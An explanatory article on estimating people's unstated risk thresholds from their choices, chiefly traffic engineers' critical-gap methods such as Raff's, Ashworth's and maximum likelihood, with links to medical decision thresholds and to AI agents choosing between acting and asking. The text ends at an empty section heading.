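# Inferring people's unstated risk thresholds from their behaviour, for use in AI decisions

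## What a risk threshold is and why it has to be inferred

A risk threshold is the level of risk at which a person switches from accepting an action to refusing it. For example, a driver waiting to join a main road refuses gaps of 3, 4 and 5 seconds between passing cars, then pulls out into a gap of 7. If the driver applies the same limit each time, the shortest gap they would accept is between 5 and 7 seconds. These choices don't narrow it further, and the driver could not name the figure if asked.

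Traffic engineers call the decision to enter or refuse a gap in traffic "gap acceptance", and a person's "critical gap" is the shortest gap they would accept. *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a chapter of a course reader from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake on a two-lane road. The driver refuses gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds in the oncoming traffic and accepts one of 19 seconds, so the critical gap lies between 12 and 19 seconds. The refusals of shorter gaps add no information, because a consistent driver, meaning one who applies the same threshold to every option offered in similar circumstances, would refuse any gap shorter than 12 seconds after refusing one of 12. Because longer gaps are safer, the critical gap also marks the greatest risk the driver would accept.

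People's stated thresholds can differ a good deal from the ones they act on, which is a reason to infer thresholds even though asking would be simpler. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience how probable drug-resistant tuberculosis must be before they would treat for it. In one exercise, the students listed the harms of treating wrongly and of wrongly failing to treat, then divided 100 points among them. The share given to wrongful treatment is the threshold, which was just over 50%. In another exercise, students from the same classes decided whether to treat patients in written cases, each with a probability of resistance that experts had agreed on, and began to treat at about 36%. The groups were small, and neither figure is the correct one, because the points reflect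 what the students thought should count after discussion, while the cases reflect what they would do for a particular patient. Still, a decision aid set to 50% would withhold treatment from patients whom students in these classes would have treated.

### Costs, beliefs and attitudes

The simplest account of where a threshold comes from weighs two costs. Let D be the cost of waiting, K the cost of the harm that acting might cause, and p the probability of that harm. Waiting costs D for certain, and acting costs pK on average, so acting is cheaper when

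p < D/K.

With D = 10 and K = 100,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Doubling both D and K leaves behaviour unchanged because the threshold depends only on their ratio. Behaviour can therefore reveal how heavily someone weighs harm against delay, but not how heavily they weigh either alone. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) use similar reasoning in reverse. They start with the probability at which an emergency-room doctor begins treatment and infer how bad the doctor considers each of the two possible errors relative to the other.

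Medicine needs a slightly different formula because waiting mainly harms patients who are ill. If treatment brings a benefit B to a sick patient and a harm H to a healthy one, it does more good than harm on average when the probability of disease exceeds H/(B + H), which is 20% when the benefit is four times the harm. This threshold is a minimum for the probability that action is needed, whereas D/K is a maximum for the probability of harm. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, and the doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between.

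A driver's critical gap depends on both D/K and how likely the driver thinks a collision is in a gap of a given length. Suppose a driver with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 believes that a 6-second gap carries that risk, and that each further second cuts the risk tenfold. The driver's critical gap is then 6 seconds. Another driver with the same threshold who thinks every gap is ten times as dangerous will wait for a 7-second gap. These beliefs are bound to differ. According to the Delft chapter, drivers estimate distance fairly well but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle, and a car that is 20 seconds away at 90 km/h is still 500 metres off.

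Risk attitude is how a person weighs an uncertain outcome against a certain one, separate from how likely they believe the outcome to be. The D/K rule assumes a neutral attitude, in which a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 is exactly as bad as a sure loss of 10. A risk-averse person finds the gamble worse than the sure loss and acts only at some lower probability. Economists usually infer this attitude from choices, so someone who prefers a sure sum to a lottery with the same average payoff counts as risk-averse. Weber and Milliman (1997), in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, objected that this mixes attitude with perception, and defined risk aversion instead as a preference for whichever option the person perceives as less risky. They had commuters choose between trains with uncertain arrival times. When the trains offered savings in time rather than losses, the commuters changed both their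 choices and their judgments of which train was riskier. For a majority, the attitude towards perceived risk stayed the same.

### Noise and the logistic choice rule

A fixed threshold predicts a clean switch, with every gap below it refused and every gap above it taken. Real drivers are less tidy, and the same person may refuse 6.2 seconds and take 5.8 a minute later. Noise is the part of choice that an observer's model leaves unexplained. The usual way to allow for it is a logistic choice rule, in which the probability of acceptance rises smoothly with the length of the gap t:

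P(accept gap t) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(t − T))).

T is the gap that the driver is as likely to take as to refuse, and it serves as the critical gap. The other parameter, b, sets how steeply the probability of acceptance rises around T. With T = 6 and b = 1.5, the driver takes a 5-second gap 18% of the time and a 7-second gap 82% of the time. With b = 5, those figures are 0.7% and 99.3%, so the driver almost always refuses the first gap and takes the second. With b = 0.5, they are 38% and 62%, so one observed choice gives little information about T.

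*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, derives the formula by assuming that a person always picks the better option. This means b need not measure carelessness. The value of each option has one part that the observer can see and another that only the person can see, such as glare on the windscreen or being late for work, so the choice looks random only to the observer. Suppose the visible advantage of going over waiting is v(t − T), and σ measures the spread of the hidden part. With the particular bell-shaped distribution that the derivation assumes, b equals v/σ. A shallow curve may therefore mean that an extra second matters little to the driver, or that the driver responds to many things the observer missed, and we cannot tell which from gap data alone.

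### Why AI systems need thresholds

To merge, a self-driving car needs its own risk threshold and an estimate of other drivers' thresholds. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulated car that infers nearby drivers' styles before choosing where to merge. In the simulation, aggressive drivers keep about 1 second behind the vehicle in front, and conservative drivers about 2. In one run, the nearer driver is aggressive and accelerates to close the gap after a half-second reaction time. The car therefore merges ahead of a more conservative driver further back. When the nearer driver is conservative, the car speeds up and merges in front of that driver. A planner that assumed everyone had the same threshold would miss openings in front of conservative drivers or provoke aggressive ones.

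Software agents that act on a user's behalf must choose between acting and asking. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for voice assistants. Let p now be the probability that an authorised user intended the action, G the gain if so, C the loss if not, and k the effort of answering a question. If a question always settles the matter, the agent should act only when p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C). This is the D/K rule again: the chance of error, 1 − p, must not exceed the effort of answering divided by everything an error loses, including the forgone gain. With k = 1, G = 10 and C = 90, the agent may act at a 1% chance of error. For an irreversible payment with C = 990, the limit drops to 0.1%. Agents are still poor at holding back. On a benchmark the paper cites, which pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry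 out, the best of 17 frontier models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

The formula is easy to apply once k and C are known. Users rarely state them, but the actions they approve or reject provide some evidence. The cost of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy supervisor. Each can search old records for a missing preference, ask about it, or continue with other parts of the task. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because it loses less time waiting for the answer. Some limits do not depend on costs. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent that does not know whether it has authorisation may request it but may not execute the action, however much the benefits outweigh the costs.

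A hospital alert system warns staff when a patient's predicted risk passes a set probability, and somebody has to choose that probability. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, the choice should reflect staffing and beds as well as the model's accuracy, since clinicians who receive too many false alarms stop trusting the alerts. *From Sentiment to Signal* works through the example of an imaginary 20-bed intensive care unit that scores each patient six times a day. An alert rate of 5% means six alerts a day, and if one in five is worth acting on, about five of the six are wasted. A unit that will tolerate only two alerts a day, with at least one in three of them useful, must hold the rate to 1.7%. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* describes a warning model whose developers set the cutoff to keep the number of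 alarms acceptable. Its warnings came about 30 minutes later than at the statistically optimal cutoff.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the rewards or penalties behind people's actions from the actions themselves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. That works for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but nobody knows quite what number to give a well-cleaned table. The largest application of IRL known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A threshold is the point at which such a trade-off changes which action a person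 chooses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the IRL problem ill-posed, because several reward functions may lead to the same best behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that scoring every action by the logarithm of how often people choose it gives a trivial solution, which fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain the behaviour.

Preference learning uses people's comparisons, ratings or choices between options to fit a model of what they want. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives each option a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers i to j at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). The gap rule has the same form, with b(t − T) as the difference in score between going and waiting. As *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the procedure, developers collect comparisons of a system's recent behaviour,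 fit the scores, train the system to score well, and repeat. Variants of it helped turn language models into chat assistants. People make the comparisons under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Pooling their answers yields a single score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents as an argument against the idea of a neutral "human preference". If one driver needs 4 seconds and another needs 8, pooling their choices gives a T near 6, which suits neither.

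### Three difficulties

Behaviour only puts bounds on a threshold. A driver's critical gap, the shortest gap in traffic they would accept, lies somewhere between the largest gap they refused and the one they took. Statisticians call such records interval-censored data. The width of the interval depends on which gaps the traffic offers. A driver who takes the first gap gives only an upper bound, and a driver who gives up and turns back gives only a lower bound. An estimate has to combine many such intervals, using the probability that a critical gap falls inside each. A 2-second gap that everyone refuses or a 30-second gap that everyone takes doesn't show how drivers differ.

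Thresholds also vary, both between people and within one person from moment to moment. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that differences between doctors' thresholds explain part of the large variation in medical practice. Variation between people and variation within one person can look identical in the data. The Delft chapter uses the logistic curve to describe a group of consistent drivers, each with a different critical gap, whereas the choice rule above uses it to describe one driver who wavers. If 18% of drivers accept a 5-second gap, and each driver appears in the record once, then perhaps 18% of them would always accept it, or perhaps all of them would accept it 18% of the time. An AI system that serves individuals has to distinguish these cases, which requires repeated observations of the same person.

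Finally, the same behaviour can come from different beliefs and values. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how closely human drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's self-driving cars and ahead of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver, and the difference persisted at matched speeds. Some of the difference may reflect which gaps were available. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may also be knowingly taking advantage of a car that will give way, or may have come to believe that cutting in ahead of it is safer, or both. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a planner that only has to predict the next cut-in, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. Better information about risk can correct a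 mistaken belief, but it will do little to reduce a willingness to take the risk.

Economists know this problem from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and many researchers took that as evidence of a taste for fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considered six hypothetical types of proposer, combining two sets of values with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer an even split, including purely selfish players who expect a lower offer to be rejected. Manski proposed asking people what probabilities they had in mind, as well as observing their choices.

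## Roadside observation: estimating thresholds from accepted and refused gaps

A camera beside a junction can record every gap in traffic that each driver refused and the one they took. Traffic engineers have been developing methods to estimate critical gaps from such recordings since 1950, mainly to calculate how many vehicles can enter from a side road. They usually want the average for drivers at a site, and sometimes the spread. The methods also work for other people who face a series of offers. For instance, Patil (2016) applied four of them to pedestrians crossing between junctions, where vehicles did not give way.

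### Why simple averages go wrong

The average accepted gap is longer than the average critical gap, because drivers rarely meet a gap that only just satisfies them. Suppose vehicles pass at random on the main road at 600 an hour, so that the average gap is 6 seconds. A driver with a critical gap of 5 seconds takes the first gap longer than that. In random traffic, a gap that has already lasted 5 seconds will last another 6 on average, so this driver's accepted gaps average 11 seconds. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, the average gap is 3 seconds, so the driver's accepted gaps average only 8. An engineer who relied on accepted gaps would conclude that heavy traffic makes people bolder, even though the driver's threshold is the same in both cases.

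Any comparison based on accepted gaps alone has this weakness, including Alhuraish and colleagues' comparison of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars and ahead of human drivers. Of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, 68.0% left less than 10 metres, against 51.8% of those ahead of human drivers. But only 9.1% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars left less than 5 metres, against 14.4% ahead of human drivers. If people had simply lowered their thresholds for Waymo cars and had the same gaps to choose from, both shares would normally have been higher ahead of Waymo cars. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that Waymo cars brake so reliably that gaps under 5 metres seldom last, which would be a difference in the gaps available and not in what drivers will accept.

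An engineer could include the refusals by pooling every decision in the recording and finding the gap length that drivers accept half the time. This estimate makes drivers look too cautious, because cautious drivers refuse many gaps before they go and so supply more than their share of the decisions. Suppose half the drivers have a critical gap of 4 seconds and half have one of 8, so half of them would accept a 6-second gap. At 600 vehicles an hour, the bolder drivers face 1.9 gaps each on average and the cautious ones 3.8, so drivers accept only 34% of the 6-second gaps in the pooled record. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, the averages are 3.8 and 14.4, and the share drops to 21%. Pooling therefore makes drivers look more cautious as traffic grows, while the average accepted gap makes them look bolder.

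A good estimator should give the same estimate for the same drivers whatever the traffic. Brilon, Koenig and Troutbeck (1999), in *Useful estimation procedures for critical gaps*, treated this as the most important test of a method. Similarly, when an AI system estimates a user's risk threshold from their approvals, the estimate should not change just because the system starts to propose a different mix of actions, such as safer ones.

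### First lags and Raff's crossing

Counting only one decision from each driver keeps cautious drivers from dominating the record. The lag method uses each driver's response to the lag, which is the time from the driver's arrival at the junction to the arrival of the next vehicle on the main road. Every driver faces exactly one lag. The method groups lags by length and calculates the share that drivers accept in each group. If drivers accept 30% of 4-second lags and 55% of 5-second lags, then about 25% of drivers have a critical gap between 4 and 5 seconds. Repeating this subtraction for each pair of neighbouring groups gives the whole distribution of critical gaps, and therefore the mean, without assuming the distribution's shape.

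The method discards everything after each driver's first decision, and it needs plenty of lags of every length. It also assumes that drivers use the same threshold on arrival as after waiting at the line. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, found that drivers at two Indian junctions demanded longer gaps on arrival than after stopping.

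Raff and Hart proposed a simpler procedure in 1950, which engineers know as Raff's method. It uses two curves. One rises with the number of accepted lags shorter than t, and the other falls with the number of refused lags longer than t. The critical value is where they cross. If 12 accepted lags are shorter than 5 seconds and 12 refused lags are longer, the estimate is 5 seconds. Later users applied the method to gaps as well as lags and replaced the counts with proportions, so that the crossing is the value of t at which

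Fₐ(t) = 1 − Fᵣ(t),

where Fₐ(t) is the proportion of accepted gaps shorter than t and Fᵣ(t) the proportion of refused gaps shorter than t. Counts and proportions give the same answer only when the record holds equal numbers of acceptances and refusals. When refusals outnumber acceptances, the counts cross at a longer gap. Raff's method needs no more than graph paper, which helps to explain why engineers still use it.

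### Ashworth's correction

Ashworth kept the pooled record and worked out how far it misleads. The engineer plots the share of gaps of each length that drivers accept, treats the resulting S-shaped curve as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and calculates

average critical gap = m − qs²,

where q is the flow on the main road in vehicles per second.

The formula corrects for cautious drivers being overrepresented in the pooled data. In random traffic, a driver with critical gap T faces e^(qT) gaps on average before going, so each driver's weight in the data grows exponentially with T. Weighting a normal distribution this way leaves its standard deviation unchanged and raises its mean by qs², which the formula subtracts. For example, if the curve has a mean of 8.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, and the road carries 600 vehicles an hour (one every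 6 seconds), the correction is 6.25/6 = 1.04 seconds and the average critical gap is 6.96 seconds. *The Analysis and Interpretation of Gap Acceptance Data* confirmed the correction by simulation and showed that some rival methods were invalid.

Engineers often state the formula using the mean and variance of the accepted gaps instead of those of the acceptance curve, but these are different quantities. In random traffic at 600 vehicles an hour, drivers whose critical gaps average 6.96 seconds would accept gaps averaging about 13 seconds, while the mean of the acceptance curve would be 8 seconds. The correction also assumes that thresholds are normally distributed and that vehicles arrive at random, but real vehicles tend to bunch up behind slow ones.

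### Logit, probit and Hewitt's iteration

The logit procedure fits the logistic choice rule to individual decisions and takes the gap that drivers are as likely to accept as to refuse. Probit does the same with the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar S shape. Both can include other influences on the decision, and the same kind of model underlies much of inverse reinforcement learning. In a study of six roundabouts, Vasconcelos, Seco and Silva (2013), in *Comparison of Procedures to Estimate Critical Headways at Roundabouts*, first modelled the advantage of going as

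V = β₀ + β₁ × gap + β₂ × waiting time.

Under this model, a driver who refuses a 6-second gap and later accepts a 5-second one is not necessarily inconsistent, because the wait may have changed the decision. Waiting time had no significant effect at most of the roundabouts, and Vasconcelos and colleagues dropped it.

In their basic form, both procedures treat each decision as if it came from a different person. A driver who refuses 14 gaps and takes the fifteenth counts 15 times, so fitting the curve to every decision reintroduces the bias from pooling. A better-fitting curve does not remove this bias, because it is still fitted to the same distorted data.

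Hewitt's method, described in *Measuring Critical Gap*, addresses this distortion directly by starting with the drivers who refused their first lag. These drivers are more cautious than average because the bolder ones have already gone. The method estimates their critical gaps from the gaps they later refused and accepted, then uses the first lags of all drivers to recover the distribution for everyone. This last step requires each driver's critical lag to equal their critical gap. The engineer starts with a provisional distribution and revises it repeatedly until it converges.

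### Maximum likelihood

Traffic engineers use "the maximum likelihood method" to mean a method that works with an interval for each driver's critical gap, although logit and probit fits also maximise a likelihood. Miller and Pretty suggested it in 1968, and Troutbeck described it in detail in 1992. For each driver, the analyst keeps only the largest gap they refused, r, and the gap they accepted, a. If the driver is consistent, their critical gap lies between r and a.

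Let F(t) be the proportion of drivers whose critical gap is no longer than t. The probability that a driver's critical gap lies between r and a is then F(a) − F(r). If drivers' thresholds are independent of one another, the probability of the whole record is the product over all n drivers:

L = [F(a₁) − F(r₁)] × [F(a₂) − F(r₂)] × … × [F(aₙ) − F(rₙ)].

The analyst chooses a shape for F, usually the log-normal, which excludes negative values and has a longer tail on the right. A computer then searches for the mean and spread that maximise L. The choice of shape seems to matter little. *Estimation of Gap Acceptance Parameters for HCM 2010 Roundabout Capacity Model Applications* (Gazzarri, Martello and colleagues, 2012) reports that an earlier German study compared three shapes and found that the estimates differed by a few thousandths of a second.

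Statisticians use the same likelihood for other interval-censored data. If a patient tests negative for an infection in March and positive in June, the infection began between the two tests. An analyst can estimate typical infection dates from many such pairs without knowing any exact date. In traffic, the product removes both distortions described above. An accepted gap of 30 seconds does not raise the estimate, because F(30) is practically 1 for any plausible mean. A driver who refuses 14 gaps contributes one factor, like every other driver. Heavier traffic may make the intervals narrower or wider, but it does not bias the estimate as long as vehicle arrivals do not depend on who is waiting.

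Suppose three drivers have the bounds (4, 7), (5, 9) and (0, 6), in seconds, and that critical gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second. If the mean is 5.5, the probabilities of the three intervals are 0.87, 0.69 and 0.69, and their product is 0.41. If the mean is 6.5, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.93 and 0.31, and their product is 0.20. If the mean is 7.3, which is the average accepted gap, the product is only about 0.03. The product is highest when the mean is very close to 5.5.

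The driver with bounds (0, 6) accepted the first lag and so contributes F(6), the probability that a driver's critical gap is at most 6 seconds. An accepted lag provides useful evidence if it is short but almost none if it is long.

The example works only because the standard deviation is given. All three intervals include the range from 5 to 6 seconds, so if the standard deviation also had to be estimated, the best fit would be zero, with every driver having the same critical gap. Wu (2012), in *Estimating Distribution Function of Critical Gaps at Unsignalized Intersections*, notes that this happens whenever the shortest accepted gap exceeds the longest refused one, and recommends the midpoint between them, which here is also 5.5. The record can show that drivers differ only if one driver refused a longer gap than another accepted.

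### Drivers missing from the analysis

Some drivers refuse a 7-second gap and then take one of 5 seconds. No fixed threshold could produce both choices, and F(5) − F(7) is negative, so researchers usually delete the driver, which can remove much of the data. Sharma and colleagues could use only about 75% of their data for maximum likelihood, and Wu reports that in some cases more than half of the measured gaps are unusable.

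The deleted drivers are not a random sample, because they tend to have waited longer. At the Kanpur junction that Sharma and colleagues filmed, the average wait was 5.34 seconds for all drivers but 4.11 seconds in the reduced data. This is expected, since a driver who waits longer sees more gaps and has more chances to refuse a long one and then accept a shorter one. Deletion also removes the evidence that a person's threshold can change, so a good fit to the remaining drivers cannot show that people are consistent.

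Many field studies also leave out drivers who took the first lag, although the likelihood can include them. This makes drivers look more cautious than they are, especially at quiet junctions. In the earlier example, equal numbers of drivers have critical gaps of 4 and 8 seconds, so the true average is 6. On a quiet road with 180 vehicles an hour, 18% of the bolder drivers and 33% of the cautious ones refuse their first lag, and the average critical gap among those who refuse is 6.6 seconds. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, most drivers of both kinds refuse the first lag, and the average is 6.2.

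Vasconcelos and colleagues studied Choupal, a roundabout in Coimbra with little conflicting traffic. They excluded drivers who had not refused a gap, to be consistent with American and German studies. The estimated threshold was 4.28 seconds by maximum likelihood, 3.90 by Raff's method and 3.54 by logit. They attribute the high maximum likelihood estimate to this exclusion, and cite a similar result from Finland.

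A refusal tells an analyst something about a person's threshold only if the person saw the gap as an option, so analysts must first decide which gaps a driver was considering. At roundabouts with two circulating lanes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried assuming that drivers entering from the right lane gave way only to the outer lane. That would have meant that many of these drivers had refused gaps of over 10 seconds, which was not credible, so the researchers counted vehicles in both lanes. *Implementing the maximum likelihood methodology to measure a driver's critical gap* discusses other hard cases, such as roads with a central refuge where drivers can cross in two stages.

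Sanik, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) describe their procedure in *Critical Gap Analysis of Merging Sections at Kuala Lumpur Middle Ring Road* as maximum likelihood, but it is not. They discarded every accepted gap of 5 seconds or less to exclude drivers who had forced their way in. They sorted accepted and refused gaps separately before averaging them, which broke the link between the lower and upper bounds on each driver's threshold. They then subtracted half the product of traffic flow and variance, although the interval likelihood needs no such correction. At one site, the subtraction lowered the estimate from 6.8 seconds to 4.6. With half as much traffic and the same gap curves, their formula would have given 5.7 seconds.

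Specialists can also get the likelihood wrong. *Stochastic highway capacity* (2025) re-examined estimates of the traffic flow at which a motorway becomes congested, another limit that engineers cannot observe directly. A likelihood formula in use since 2005 had been derived incorrectly. It underestimated the probability of congestion starting in light traffic and overestimated it in heavy traffic. The corrected formula fit observations better in two datasets.

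### The simulation test

Nobody can check an estimate against drivers' real critical gaps, but in a simulation the researcher sets the critical gaps and can see whether a method recovers them. *A Review of the Ramsey-Routledge Method for Gap Acceptance Times* (Troutbeck, 1975) used simulation to examine an easy procedure that sorts gaps into classes. Its estimates were off by about half a class width. Narrower classes reduced the error, but the formula could then assign a negative share of drivers to some critical gaps.

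Brilon ran a much larger test, which *Candidate Models*, a chapter of an American report on stop-controlled junctions, describes in detail. The test simulated a main road and a side road with 46 combinations of traffic volumes, running each for 10 hours. Each simulated driver had their own critical gap, averaging 5.8 seconds for roads with traffic at 50 km/h and 7.2 seconds for roads with traffic at 70 km/h. Brilon applied seven estimation methods to the simulated recordings and checked whether the estimates changed with traffic volume.

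Maximum likelihood estimates were never more than 0.15 seconds from the true average, and their errors showed no trend as traffic increased on either road. Hewitt's method came within 0.2 seconds, also without a trend, but its estimates were slightly more scattered when traffic was very light. Siegloch's method, which counts how many queued vehicles enter gaps of different lengths, gave estimates that were close to the true average but widely scattered, and that depended somewhat on main-road flow. A logit model that used both lags and gaps gave inaccurate estimates that changed strongly with traffic. Of the methods tested, only maximum likelihood and Hewitt's gave consistent results across traffic flows, so Raff's and Ashworth's did not.

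The simulation drew critical gaps from a shifted Erlang distribution, while the maximum likelihood estimator assumed a log-normal, so the estimator did not benefit from an exact match. Ashworth's formula was at a greater disadvantage because neither the thresholds nor the arrivals had the form it requires, and real junctions are unlikely to fit it better.

Many earlier studies had reported that critical gaps vary with traffic volume, delay or the layout of a junction. *Candidate Models* reports a strong suspicion that much of this variation, and perhaps most of it, came from the estimators. Researchers usually studied different layouts at different sites, each with its own level of traffic. If an estimator drifts with traffic, it will produce a difference between the sites even when their drivers have identical thresholds. For example, shorter critical gaps at a busy junction may show that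 drivers there are impatient, or only that the researcher used a method whose estimates fall as traffic rises. The size of the reported effect cannot show which explanation is right, but re-estimating it with a method that passed the test would help.

Each simulated driver kept the same critical gap however long they queued, as maximum likelihood assumes. *Candidate Models* reports that later simulations with drivers whose critical gaps varied supported the main conclusions, so the ranking of methods does not seem to depend on perfect consistency. This is more reassuring about the average critical gap than about its spread across drivers, because an estimator that gives each driver one fixed threshold has to treat any variation within a driver as a difference between drivers.

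### Comparisons on real roads

Researchers in Portugal, Italy and India have applied several methods to the same recordings. Raff's method nearly always gives shorter critical gaps than maximum likelihood.

| Site | Raff (s) | Maximum likelihood (s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choupal, Coimbra | 3.90 | 4.28 | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Rainha Santa, Coimbra | 3.65 | 3.73 | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
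| Pisa | 3.38 | 3.80 | Gazzarri and colleagues |
| Massa, left lane | 3.82 | 4.05 | Gazzarri and colleagues |
| Kanpur | 3.70 | 4.61 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Bikaner | 2.80 | 3.61 | Sharma and colleagues |

In Portugal, Raff's estimate was lower in 10 of the 12 entry lanes. Logit gave the lowest estimates of all at the busy VR Taveiro roundabout, 2.75 and 2.56 seconds for its two lanes, compared with 3.25 and 3.19 from maximum likelihood. Siegloch's estimate depended heavily on how Vasconcelos and colleagues defined a queue. At Rainha Santa, the critical gap was 3.37 seconds when they counted vehicles as queued if each moved up within 4 seconds of the one before, and 4.15 seconds when they raised that limit to 6 seconds.

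Vasconcelos and colleagues then used each estimate to predict how many vehicles could enter the roundabouts, and compared the predictions with counts from congested minutes. Predictions based on maximum likelihood, Raff's method and Wu's revision of it were consistently accurate, and none was clearly best. Those based on logit and Siegloch's method were less accurate at two sites. One-minute counts vary a lot by chance, so this check can reveal a bad estimate but can hardly distinguish between three similar ones.

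In Tuscany, Gazzarri and colleagues found Raff's estimates 5 to 13% below maximum likelihood in every lane they studied. They also tried a simpler method, which takes the midpoint between each driver's largest refused gap and the gap they accepted, then the median across drivers. Those estimates were within 6% of maximum likelihood. However, they filmed at peak hours, when heavy traffic keeps many gaps short. On a quiet road, where drivers often accept gaps far above their minimum, the midpoints would be too high.

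### Revisions of Raff's method

Wu's revision keeps Raff's two curves but uses them to estimate the whole distribution of critical gaps. At each length t, the estimated share of drivers with a critical gap no longer than t is

F(t) = Fₐ(t) / [Fₐ(t) + 1 − Fᵣ(t)].

The two terms in the denominator are equal at Raff's crossing, so F(t) is one half. Wu concludes that Raff's method finds the median critical gap, not the mean. A few very cautious drivers raise the mean more than the median, which would make Raff's figure too low as an estimate of the mean.

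This accounts for only part of the difference in the field. For Pisa, maximum likelihood gave a mean of 3.80 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.89. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of about 3.70 seconds, but Raff's method gave 3.38, so some other source of bias must explain most of the shortfall.

Wu's formula works in a spreadsheet, doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, and can include inconsistent drivers. When Wu used only the gaps that maximum likelihood can use, the two methods agreed to within 0.2 seconds. When he included all accepted and refused gaps, the estimates fell by about 15% on average. Some of that fall may reflect real inconsistency, but the formula also responds to short refusals, which add no information once a consistent driver has refused a longer gap. Each extra 1-second refusal raises Fᵣ(t) and so lowers the estimated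 critical gap. Since drivers on busy roads refuse more short gaps, estimates from all gaps can drift with traffic, the same problem that undermined earlier methods. Keeping only each driver's longest refused gap avoids most of this, but discards some of the data Wu wanted to keep.

### Measured and perceived gaps

All these methods use the gap measured by a camera, but drivers respond to the gap they perceive. Sharma and colleagues built this into their model, in which drivers tend to overestimate short gaps and underestimate long ones, and also make random errors. A driver goes when the perceived gap exceeds a mental threshold, the critical gap. Researchers can't recover this threshold in seconds from the recordings, because doubling both it and every perceived gap would leave all choices unchanged. Only the ratio of the threshold to the scale of perception is identifiable, meaning that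 enough data would determine its value.

For practical use, Sharma and colleagues convert the result into measured seconds. They choose the gap length so that the share of arriving gaps longer than it equals the share the model predicts drivers will accept. This gave 4.40 seconds at Kanpur and 3.60 at Bikaner, fairly close to the maximum likelihood estimates and well above those from Raff's method. Ashworth's method gave 3.69 and 3.00 seconds.

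Sharma and colleagues then compared the methods using drivers' waiting time, which they could measure. They calculated an average wait from each method's critical gap and the pattern of traffic. Drivers at Kanpur actually waited 5.34 seconds on average, while the new model predicted 4.94 seconds, Raff's method 3.42 and Ashworth's 3.32. The order was much the same at Bikaner. This is good evidence that the two older methods underestimated the critical gap at these junctions.

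The result for maximum likelihood is harder to interpret. The method did badly when Sharma and colleagues compared its predicted wait at Kanpur, 5.58 seconds, with the 4.11 seconds that drivers in the reduced data had waited. But 5.58 is closer than the new model's 4.94 to the average wait of all drivers. That comparison is also flawed, because the prediction came from the reduced data. A fairer test would keep the drivers who contradicted themselves and score every method on the same people.

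The new model also has two weaknesses. First, it gives every driver the same critical gap and attributes their different choices to errors of perception. If drivers' critical gaps do differ, cautious drivers are again over-represented in the pooled decisions, and the model does not correct for this. Second, the conversion into measured seconds depends on which gaps arrive at the site, so the model would estimate a different critical gap for the same drivers in different traffic.

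## Modelling differences between people and changes within one person

*Generalized Gap Acceptance Models for Unsignalized Intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) describes three traditional models of how drivers' critical gaps vary. In the basic model, every driver has the same fixed critical gap. In the consistent model, critical gaps differ between drivers, but each driver keeps the same one for as long as they wait. In the inconsistent model, a driver draws a new critical gap at random each time a gap arrives.

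Whether thresholds vary between people or within one person affects predictions even when the average threshold is the same. Suppose the average critical gap is 6 seconds and 1,200 vehicles an hour pass at random. If every driver needs 6 seconds, a driver faces 7.4 gaps on average, including the one they take. If half the drivers always need 4 seconds and half always need 8, the average rises to 9.1, because the cautious drivers refuse so many gaps. If each driver switches at random between 4 and 8 seconds from gap to gap, the average is only 6.0, because a driver who refuses one 5-second gap may accept the next 5-second gap.

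Abhishek and colleagues report that critics call the inconsistent model unrealistic, because a driver's caution is unlikely to change much from one gap to the next. But assuming perfect consistency is too strict, because some drivers do behave inconsistently, and researchers delete them from maximum likelihood analyses.

### Impatience and selection

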